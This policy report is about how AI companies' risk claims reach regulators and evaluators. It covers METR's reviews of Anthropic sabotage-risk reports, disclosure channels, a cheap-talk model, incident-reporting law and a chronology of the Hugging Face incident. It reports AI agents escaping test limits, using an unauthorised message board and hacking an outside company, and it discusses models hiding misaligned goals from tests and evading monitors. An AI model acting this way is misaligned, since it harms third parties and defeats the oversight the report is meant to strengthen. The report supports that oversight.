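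Anthropic did not think the incidents had overturned its argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August risk report as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company raised the rating because it was less sure, and on 31 August it was still analysing what had happened. Opus 5.5 seems to behave better than its predecessors, at least in Anthropic's tests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it got the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behaviour audit.

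A legislator can conclude that Anthropic became less confident about its models in general and gave the incidents as its reason. She can also conclude that its July assessment did not account for at least one relevant event, and reasonably ask what else the scans might have missed.

She can't conclude that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5, or that the chance of a catastrophe has doubled, because neither statement gives a number. She also can't be sure the two ratings describe the same thing, because "significantly harmful outcomes" might include events less severe than "catastrophic harm". And she can't infer from "low" that the risk is acceptable, because that is a separate judgement.

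The Opus 5.5 summary could also mislead her by mentioning outside testing just before the misalignment rating. The testing supports a different finding, that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers. A hurried reader could easily think outsiders had confirmed the "low" misalignment rating.

The most useful question for her to ask Anthropic is which steps of its argument the incidents weakened. Anthropic can answer this because the August risk report divides the argument into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Another is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. She could then ask what would bring the rating back to "very low" and what would raise it again.

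### How METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports

Most outsiders can't expect answers to such questions, but METR could when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. Its written reviews are the best public record of an outsider testing a company's risk argument.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025, together with an internal review and one by METR, as practice for obligations it might later take on.

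According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report, the redacted version, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of its capability thresholds. Early on, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of facts that METR's judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

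METR then followed up in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how it had calculated the growth in computing power between models, and whether training might have made the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it was doing. It also asked about a deceptive persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it, a question any reviewer could ask with almost no effort.

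For each claim in the report, METR judged whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, using "critical" only for those likely to affect the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version had 9 and 3. Anthropic had dealt with some of the objections by revising the report or supplying more information. Review should lead to such fixes, but they mean the published list understates how much METR originally found wrong, so METR gives both sets of figures.

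The main disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the report was too vague about which tasks counted as complex, and that simpler misaligned reasoning could in theory have gone unnoticed. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, because the model's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

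#### Judging what the company removed

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, using four criteria:

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Scope | How much did the company remove, and what kind of information was it? |
| Justification | Are the company's stated reasons good ones? |
| Balance | Do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing? |
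| Materiality | Does any removed passage bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? |

Materiality is probably the most useful of these to a reader who can't see the removed text. If a reviewer says that none of it affects the reviewer's objections, the reader can argue about the public version with some confidence.

In 2025, METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. The only ones material to its assessment covered the increase in computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added a note to the public report that it had shared this information with METR. Anthropic also made the redacted text available to its technical employees more broadly, so many of them would have been able to see if a cut concealed something embarrassing (Anthropic, 2025).

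METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March. This time Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version. METR thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR would have given a fuller reason for one redaction, and thought Anthropic could have released part of another passage with little downside.

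The four criteria cover only text removed from the report. Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence that was never in the report, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. For example, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether the model could complete hidden side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes. Readers know about the problem from METR's review.

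#### What METR still disputed

METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it said it was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might recognise when it was being tested, and the tests had missed some less serious misbehaviour that was found elsewhere. METR also objected that Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff to show that the model's abilities were limited.

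Two other objections concern parts of a testable claim that companies seem to find hard to supply. METR wanted Anthropic to state one more assumption, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. METR also objected that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. METR had similarly asked the company in 2025 to say which results would change its mind if they came out differently.

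METR also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January incident involved an early version of that model, but Anthropic did not find it until August, so METR could not have considered it in March. Reviewers testing a company's argument usually have to work from the facts the company has found. But Anthropic found this incident because it was collecting transcripts for METR, which is a good reason to ask for raw records as well as written answers. Separate terms determine how much an evaluator can see and publish when its staff work inside the company.

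### What developers could disclose about internal use

To test a claim about a model that only a company's staff use, outsiders need facts that they can get only from the company. Charnock and colleagues list the facts a developer should disclose, under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Besides the questions about autonomy and human review described earlier, the list covers how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models, which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and how often the company reviews its rules.

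They count a model as internally deployed if it does tasks that shape the company's research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. The more usual definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, so a company could say nothing about a publicly available model that also helps to build its successor.

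For companies that find the whole list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- Broadly, how do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

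The answers would supply several parts of a testable claim, including the models covered and some of what would lead the company to act. An outsider should also ask what the company is assuming and which decision it is about to make, because the answers wouldn't reveal either. Charnock and colleagues want fresh answers every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The law in some places now requires part of this.

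The security and commercial reasons for secrecy given earlier apply to many of these answers. A misaligned model, as well as an attacker, might use a description of the monitors to evade them. If a company's computing figures showed a large shift towards internal research, competitors might feel they had to speed up their own research.

Charnock and colleagues reply that most of these problems disappear if the public gets a summary and regulators or trusted evaluators get the details. A company could briefly withhold facts about a new model family, or publish proportions instead of raw computing figures. It could also say a lot about how it trains models to behave well, since this reveals few weaknesses, and withhold information about the specific systems that detect misbehavior.

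This seems a good answer to the security objection and most of the commercial one, but it is weaker on incentives. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company that has to report what it finds may look less hard, and that a company with weak practices may defend them by pointing to a competitor with worse ones.

Outsiders also can't easily check what they receive. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks, but think it has little incentive to mislead because others could later use its written statements against it. That may be too optimistic, because a written record deters a developer only if someone later discovers the truth. Anthropic took about seven months to discover an incident in its own tests that it had no apparent wish to hide.

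### Does the structure give false precision?

A sceptic could object that all this makes guesses look like measurements. Anthropic graded the steps of its August argument with terms such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a reader may assume that somebody has measured the difference.

Combining the steps makes this worse. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model has hidden dangerous goals at 1 in 20, and the chance that its safeguards would fail to stop such a model at 1 in 10. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 200. Each figure looks reasonable by itself, but the result may be too low if the second figure came from tests on ordinary models. A model that can hide its goals from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. If the safeguards would fail against that kind of model half the time, the risk is 1 in 40, five times as high.

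The August rating gives the sceptic some further support. Anthropic chose "low" even though it thought its arguments probably still justified "very low". That was arguably prudent, but it means the rating rested partly on a judgement outside the numbered claims, so nobody could have reproduced it just by checking them.

The reply is that ordinary prose contains the same guesses but makes them harder to find. Because Anthropic had numbered its claims, METR could accept the conclusion on Opus 4.6 while recording that it was uncertain about the third claim, and readers can judge whether the conclusion holds without that claim. If the company had written only that its model was safe, METR would have had much less to assess. The August report also has a limitations section, which includes the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

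The reply is right as long as writers keep measurements and judgements apart. "The monitoring caught 194 of 200 staged attempts" is a measurement, while "We think real attempts would look similar" is a judgement. Writers should state the judgement in words, not as a number, and say whose it is. If a company multiplies its estimates, it should give a range and say whether the things it estimated could go wrong together.

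Length is a more practical problem. The August report runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for how much the company revealed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", but complained about having another document of that size to read every so often. A legislative aide who covers twenty other subjects won't read it. The company should open the report with a one-paragraph summary that gives the page where each point is argued in full.

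## Choosing the channel for a given claim

An aide may need only a one-paragraph summary, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs the full argument, and probably some of the passages that the company removed. The same claim may therefore have to go through more than one channel, each of which loses some of the content.

The table compares eight channels. "Candour" means how freely people admit weaknesses and doubts, and a high speed rating means the claim arrives quickly. The ratings are rough judgements about a typical case.

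| Channel | Detail | Candour | Outside verification | Speed | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Medium: competitors and attackers read it too | Low: lawyers clear it, and admissions are costly | Medium: anyone can test the reasoning, but few can check the facts | Low: drafting and clearance take weeks | High: anyone can quote it later |
| Confidential report to a regulator | High: it can include secrets | Medium: it brings no bad publicity, but the reader may impose penalties | Medium: the regulator can ask for more, but may have no access to the model | Medium: quick for incidents, periodic for the rest | Low: the public can't see it |
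| Private briefing | Medium: time is short, but the listener can ask questions | Medium: nobody publishes it, but the speaker still represents the company | Low: the listener seldom gets the data | High: a call can happen the same day | Low: there may be no record |
| Testimony | Low: a witness has minutes | Medium: witnesses prepare with lawyers but can't choose the questions | Medium: legislators can call other witnesses | Low: it waits for a hearing | High: it goes on the public record |
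| Consultation response | Medium: there is room for argument, but the government sets the questions | Low: the company is arguing for a position | Medium: critics can answer a published response | Low: it waits for a consultation | Medium: governments may publish only part of it |
| Evaluator's report | High: evaluators may see internal records | Medium: evaluators have no model to sell, but they want access next time | High: outsiders did the checking | Low: access, testing and review take weeks | Medium: it depends on the right to publish |
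| Expert meeting under non-attribution rules | Medium: people can explain their reasons but shouldn't reveal secrets | High: nobody can quote them by name | Low: readers can't trace a claim to its source | Medium: the discussion is quick, but gathering people takes time | Low: nobody answers for what they said |
| Secondment | High: the secondee sees daily work | High: people talk freely to a colleague | Medium: the secondee sees the records but has ties to both sides | Low: it takes months to arrange | Low: the public learns little of what the secondee saw |

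No channel rates high on both candour and public accountability. This is the main reason to use two channels, such as a confidential report and a public summary.

Most of the channels also depend on the company's willingness to speak. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices comes from deliberate disclosure by the developers, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a law requires it. It also calls for outside assessments to reach the developer and everyone else who may have to act on them. For example, if an evaluator finds a flaw in one company's model, businesses that have built products on that model need to know too.

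Evaluators can compare companies, which no company's own report can do. Charnock and colleagues mention a recent METR risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But others can withdraw that access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In a letter that month, UK AISI said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. In October, the British minister for AI said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute's agreements with the developers are still voluntary.

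### Meetings without attribution, and secondments

The best-known non-attribution rule comes from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. People at a meeting under the Chatham House Rule may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else took part. *Chatham House Rule*, a guide for events at the research institute Resources for the Future, dates the Rule's formal adoption to 1927 and says it helps groups obtain more candid information.

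The Chatham House Rule protects the speaker's identity but not the information shared. If a safety researcher describes an unpublished weakness in her company's monitoring, everyone in the room is free to use that information afterwards. For anything more sensitive, Chatham House suggests an "off the record" meeting. The organiser should define the phrase, because people understand it differently. Neither arrangement releases an employee from a confidentiality agreement with her employer.

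Anonymity is also weak when few people could have made the statement. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so "one developer's monitoring missed an escape attempt" may identify the company, and perhaps the researcher. An organiser can reduce this risk by inviting several people from each company and by agreeing with participants at the end which points they may repeat. The meeting is useful for learning what insiders doubt, but anyone who wants to rely on a fact from it needs to find a citable source for it.

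In a secondment, an employee works for another organisation for a limited time and then usually returns. A regulator's official could spend six months with a safety team, or a safety researcher could do the same at the regulator. Either would learn things that nobody thinks to write down. But divided loyalties may lead a secondee to soften a judgement about colleagues or take useful information back to their employer.

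A British dispute about one person holding two roles at once raises questions that also apply to secondments. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. When he took a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair, Chi Onwurah MP, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a clear conflict of interest. In her letter to the minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what assessment the government had made beforehand, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. The two employers should answer these questions in writing before a secondment starts. They should also bar the secondee from decisions about the home employer and agree on who pays.

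### What an unsupported statement is worth

In a private briefing, the listener often has only the company's word. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models this situation. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because sending it doesn't in itself help or hurt either side, and the receiver can't check it. Sobel and Crawford found that the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the message can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof, but the theorem stands.

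Suppose the risk from a model, r, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the company knows r. The regulator chooses a response, a, and wants it to match the risk, so its loss is (a − r)². The company would like a response 0.1 weaker, so its loss is (a − (r − 0.1))². Each side knows what the other wants.

The company can't credibly report an exact figure. If the regulator believed whatever it heard, a company with a risk of 0.8 would report 0.7 to get the response it prefers. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1 to the reported figure, so the company would then report 0.6, and so on.

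The company can credibly send one of two messages, "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the regulator knows only that the risk is between 0 and 0.7, so its best response is the average, 0.35. On hearing "high", it chooses 0.85. A company whose risk is exactly 0.7 would like a response of 0.6. Both responses are 0.25 away from that, so its loss is 0.0625 whichever message it sends. A company with slightly lower risk prefers 0.35 and one with slightly higher risk prefers 0.85, so neither gains by lying.

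For a preference gap b and a cut at c, the company's ideal response at the cut has to lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.5 + 2b.

When the gap is 0.1, the company says "low" for any risk below the cut of 0.7. Widening the gap to 0.25 moves the cut to 1, so the company always says "low" and the regulator learns nothing.

Adding more messages doesn't help, because by the same reasoning each range has to be 4b shorter than the one below it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) gives this condition for a sender who wants a stronger response, for whom each range is longer than the one below it. With a gap of b = 0.1, three ranges would need lengths of 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, which is impossible. With a gap of 0.25 or more, no message can be informative, because the second range would have to be at least 1 shorter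 than the first and the whole scale is only 1 long.

A company's unsupported claim can still be useful to a regulator. Compared with no message, the two messages "low" and "high" reduce the regulator's average loss by 63%, from about 0.083 to about 0.031. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from "low", which covers 70% of the scale, while "high" narrows the risk to the top 30%. A regulator should therefore learn more from a company's warning than from its reassurance. It should also give an unsupported "3.2%" no more weight than an unsupported "low", because only the company's word supports the extra precision.

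Kartik cites a result by the economist Wouter Dessein that, in this example, whenever the company's word is informative at all, the regulator would do even better to let the company choose the response. With a gap of 0.1, the company's choice would always be 0.1 too weak, for a loss of only 0.01. Using this result to argue for self-regulation assumes that the gap is small, known and the same at every level of risk. A company with a large investment in one AI model may want a much weaker response just when the risk is high. Kartik also shows that the result can reverse when the company has strong enough reasons not to lie.

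### What the model leaves out

Verifiable evidence changes the result most. Suppose a company can prove its level of risk or stay silent, but can't lie. If the regulator treats silence as a sign of the highest risk, a company with a risk of 0.9 does better to prove it. Silence then suggests a risk above 0.9, so companies just above that level have a reason to disclose too, and so on until nearly every company has disclosed its risk. Economists call this unravelling. It requires the company to have the proof and the regulator to know that it does. Anthropic didn't discover its January incident until August, so anyone who read its silence in July as concealment would have been wrong.

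Penalties for lying reduce understatement but don't eliminate it. In Kartik's model, the penalty for a lie grows with its size. When the model is applied to a company that wants a weak response, the company still understates its risk. The regulator corrects for this, so a company that reported its true figure would look riskier than it is. As the penalties rise, the understatement shrinks and the figures become more informative, although the safest companies all still make the most reassuring claim available. Strong enough penalties can make a message informative even when the gap is 0.25 or somewhat more.

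Lying also has worse consequences for the speaker in some channels than in others. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, models a sender who uses both kinds of channel. An aide can therefore ask whether the company has repeated a claim from a briefing in a filing where someone can penalise it for lying.

Repeated dealings can discourage a company from misleading a regulator, because a company that does so this year may not be believed next year. This only works if the deception is discovered and the company cares enough about being believed later, which it may not if it thinks the next model release will decide its future. A company could also be honest about small matters so that the regulator believes it when it misleads about a large one.

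Safety staff may want a different regulatory response than their employer does. If a researcher prefers a response only 0.05 weaker than the regulator does, she can credibly send three messages, with cuts at about 0.53 and 0.87. If she wants exactly what the regulator wants, she can give the figure itself. If she wants a response 0.1 stronger, the cut moves to 0.3, and "low" becomes the more precise message. So reassurance from someone known to be worried is more informative than the same words from a lobbyist. This holds only if she speaks for herself. If the company's lawyers have edited her message, the regulator should read it as the company's.

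### Bodies that answer to both sides

A regulator can avoid relying on either side's word if a body that both sides trust does the checking. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, describe "boundary organizations", which work between science and politics and answer to both. They meet three criteria:

- They give people the opportunity, and sometimes a reason, to create boundary objects such as shared forms and reports, or standard agreements that change how both sides work.
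- They involve people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate.
- They have a separate line of accountability to each side.

The Health Effects Institute is probably the most useful of these cases for AI. In the late 1970s, American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disputed the science behind air pollution rules. A 1977 law required the industry to prove that its products did not threaten public health, but the EPA doubted it could trust the industry's research. An executive at an engine maker and an EPA official persuaded both sides to fund a new institute equally, with about $3 million each.

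The sponsors approve appointments to the institute's board and say what research they need, but the board then acts independently. One committee chooses and oversees the studies. Another reviews the results, and the institute publishes its review with the investigators' report. In 1993, the National Academy of Sciences found that the research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. It recommended that the institute find sponsors beyond the car industry and worry less about balanced funding.

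Accountability to both sides doesn't guarantee that an organisation will survive either. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had Democrats and Republicans on its governing board and a reputation for neutrality, but a new Republican Congress abolished it in 1995, mainly to show fiscal discipline. Bernstein and Compagnon (2017), in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, think politics is more likely to distort science than to be disciplined by it. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, emphasise who takes part and how the body is governed, which an organiser can at least decide.

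Of the bodies that work on AI risk, the International AI Safety Report is closest in form, with its government-nominated panel and independent writers. But it reviews published evidence and doesn't test models, so it can't settle a dispute about one company's safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, employs scientists and publishes research, so it meets the first two criteria fairly well. But it is formally accountable to ministers because it is a directorate of a government department. Its new vice-chair is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). METR has the opposite weakness, because no legislature or ministry can require it to examine anything.

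None of the three has the Health Effects Institute's arrangement, in which both the regulator and the regulated companies pay and neither controls the findings. An AI version would also need guaranteed access to models and would have to work much faster, because a three-year study is no use for a model that its developer replaces in three months.

### Trying the choice on three claims

Someone with a claim to send, or a regulator deciding how to ask for one, can work through five steps:

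1. Decide who has to act on the claim, and by when.
2. Work out what publication would damage. Security and trade secrets can justify keeping something private, but embarrassment can't.
3. Ask whether the recipient can check the claim. If not, ask how far the sender's interests differ from the recipient's.
4. Choose the fastest channel that gives the person who has to act enough detail. Then add another for whatever it lacks, which will usually be verification or a public record.
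5. Set a date for publishing what can be published, and name an outsider who will say whether the rest needed to stay private.

**An urgent incident.** If staff find on a Friday evening that a model under test has broken into another company's network and may still be there, the right channel is the telephone, because the other company and any government body that can help have to act that night. Nobody needs to verify the claim first, since a false alarm does much less harm than a delay and a company has little reason to invent a warning about itself. The AI company then sends a confidential written report within whatever deadline the law sets and preserves the logs so that others can check its account. It publishes the account once the weakness is fixed.

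Legislators get involved later, and their questions can put the government's answer on record but can't contain an attack. In her 4 September letter to the minister, Onwurah also asked about the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate, and said that she intended to publish the reply.

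**A contested forecast.** A company predicts that by the end of next year its models will let a novice carry out cyberattacks that now require an expert. Nobody has to act on the prediction immediately, and nobody can check it yet. A private briefing would be a poor choice, because the listener may not even know whether the company is more likely to understate the danger to avoid regulation or overstate it to make its technology look important.

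*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risks. Models of catastrophic AI risk can't be validated against past records, as flood models can, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Adding detail can make the estimates look more accurate than they are. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of expected annual damage and still identify the same protective measure as the most helpful, which may be all that a legislator needs.

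A company's forecasters should first discuss a forecast with outside experts under a non-attribution rule, where participants can say which assumptions they doubt. Experts who understand both AI and the field under threat are scarce, so the organiser should look for them early. A public document should then give the range of estimates, the assumptions behind each, and the events that would prompt a revision, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack. A controlled trial can test part of the forecast sooner by measuring how much a current model helps novice hackers. The forecasters can then compare the result with their assumptions.

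How cautious the published figure should be depends on the decision it informs. Jackson and colleagues think a rough or low estimate may be enough for choosing between protective measures, but that setting a limit on acceptable risk may require an upper bound. Many current methods cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so their estimates may be closer to a lower bound.

**A commercially sensitive test result.** Suppose a company finds that a cheaper training method has made an unreleased model much better at hacking. A regulator needs to know about the hacking but may never need the details of the method, which competitors would want. The company can keep the method private while sending the regulator the test scores in a confidential report, letting an evaluator repeat the tests, and publishing a general statement of what the model can do.

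Charnock and colleagues note that a company may be more open with evaluators who agree to keep their findings confidential. But the public would then never hear about a bad result. A reasonable compromise is for the company and the evaluator to agree before the tests that the evaluator may publish three things: that the review took place, whether it supports the company's conclusion, and whether anything withheld bears on a disagreement between the two. If the company refuses, the regulator should give the company's public statement about the model no more weight than any other unsupported claim.

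## Reporting to regulators and government testing institutes

A company chooses what goes into a briefing or a public document. A law that requires it to report incidents sets who must be told and how soon, but the company still decides first whether an event counts as an incident.

### From an internal finding to an official notice

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines how the company handles possible incidents. Staff may learn of one from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. They rate its severity, look for the cause and contain the damage. The company then works out whether any law requires a report and, if so, sends the relevant information to the authorities by the deadline.

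Safety staff matter most at the start of the reporting process, because they often run the test in which something goes wrong and can read the model's written reasoning to see whether it misunderstood an instruction or was deliberately working around a control. Their findings still have to reach someone who can act on them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders handling a security incident in the same system either didn't know about the message board or didn't see why it mattered.

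OpenAI next classifies the incident. It uses definitions meant for day-to-day decisions, with a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and only afterwards compares the event with the legal definitions. The first label therefore affects who gets involved. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reported that the company handled another case, in which its agents filled a dormant German wiki with messages, as misalignment. OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later explained that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

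Lawyers then decide whether the event meets a legal definition and how to describe it. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI relied on outside lawyers and on experts hired to help those lawyers, including the security company CrowdStrike. American companies often hire investigators through lawyers because this may keep the findings out of a later lawsuit.

Safety staff seem to lose influence at this point. They supply the facts, but the incident section of OpenAI's governance framework doesn't specify who decides whether to report, or give the people who found the problem a right to see the notice. A company could fix this with little effort by having one of those people read the draft notice and record whether it is accurate.

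A first notice is usually incomplete, so the follow-up questions matter. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, pointed out that OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face left out what data the agents had reached, how long they had access, and what software they had exploited. The description of the second model involved also changed. In July it was a pre-release model, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, but in August OpenAI described it as a research prototype it had never intended to release. When following up, a regulator should ask to speak to the engineer who ran the test as well as the company's lawyer.

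Publication comes last, if at all. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process that gives safety staff a larger role. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for cases ready to publish and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases, including any where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable, even though outsiders most need to hear about these cases quickly.

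### What the law requires in December 2026

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. In the table, a model's "weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

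| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches (including theft of weights) named explicitly | Critical safety incidents; also regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
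| To whom | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months | 72 hours |
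| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same | Exempt from public-records requests; the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 | Broadly as in California |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | In use, but voluntary; companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act | In force since January 2026 | Not yet in force; starts on 1 January 2027 |

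The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Under the Code, a company also sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

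Article 73 of the Act places a separate duty on providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the duty's starting date, but the EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

The reporting period generally starts when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline.

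### How testing agreements differ

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, get access to models through voluntary agreements. CAISI, under an earlier name, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release.

A testing agreement lets officials choose the tests and see the results for themselves, usually before anything has gone wrong, whereas a reporting duty requires the company to describe an incident after it has happened. Refusing to renew a testing agreement may damage a company's relations with a government, but failing to report an incident may be illegal.

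Pre-release testing and incident reporting can't replace each other. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype, so a testing agreement limited to models intended for release would not have covered it. A regulator that waits for incident reports won't learn what a model can do until after an incident.

The EU has more formal power. Since August, its AI Office has been able to request access to the most capable models, but the terms can take a long time to settle. In July, the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over how to test its Mythos model, although Anthropic had already given access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Swissinfo reports that the Commission wanted to test the model without endangering essential infrastructure or letting Anthropic obtain sensitive information. Such information could include which weaknesses in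 a power grid most worry the testers.

A government test can also cause an incident, as UK AISI's did in the case it reported in August. A testing agreement should therefore specify who tells the owner of an affected system and whether the institute can pass what it learns to a regulator. Companies may be less willing to share models with an institute that reports to an enforcement agency, but if the institute must stay silent when a company breaks the law, it will struggle to justify its public funding.

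### Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report and summary, both published on 26 August. The Artifactory service supplied software packages to agents inside OpenAI's isolated test environment. ExploitGym tests how well models can exploit security flaws.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
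| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that Artifactory had an intruder with administrator access, and took it offline | The leaders in charge did not understand the role of the message board |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI reported a flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog, then resumed hacking tests | OpenAI and JFrog knew about the flaw |
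| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public, but not that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected | OpenAI still did not know |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to credentials that Hugging Face had already found to be stolen | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
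| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |
| By 23 July | OpenAI notified the European Commission | EU officials |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its report; METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, published their own review of the models' behaviour | The public learned of the warnings in May and June |

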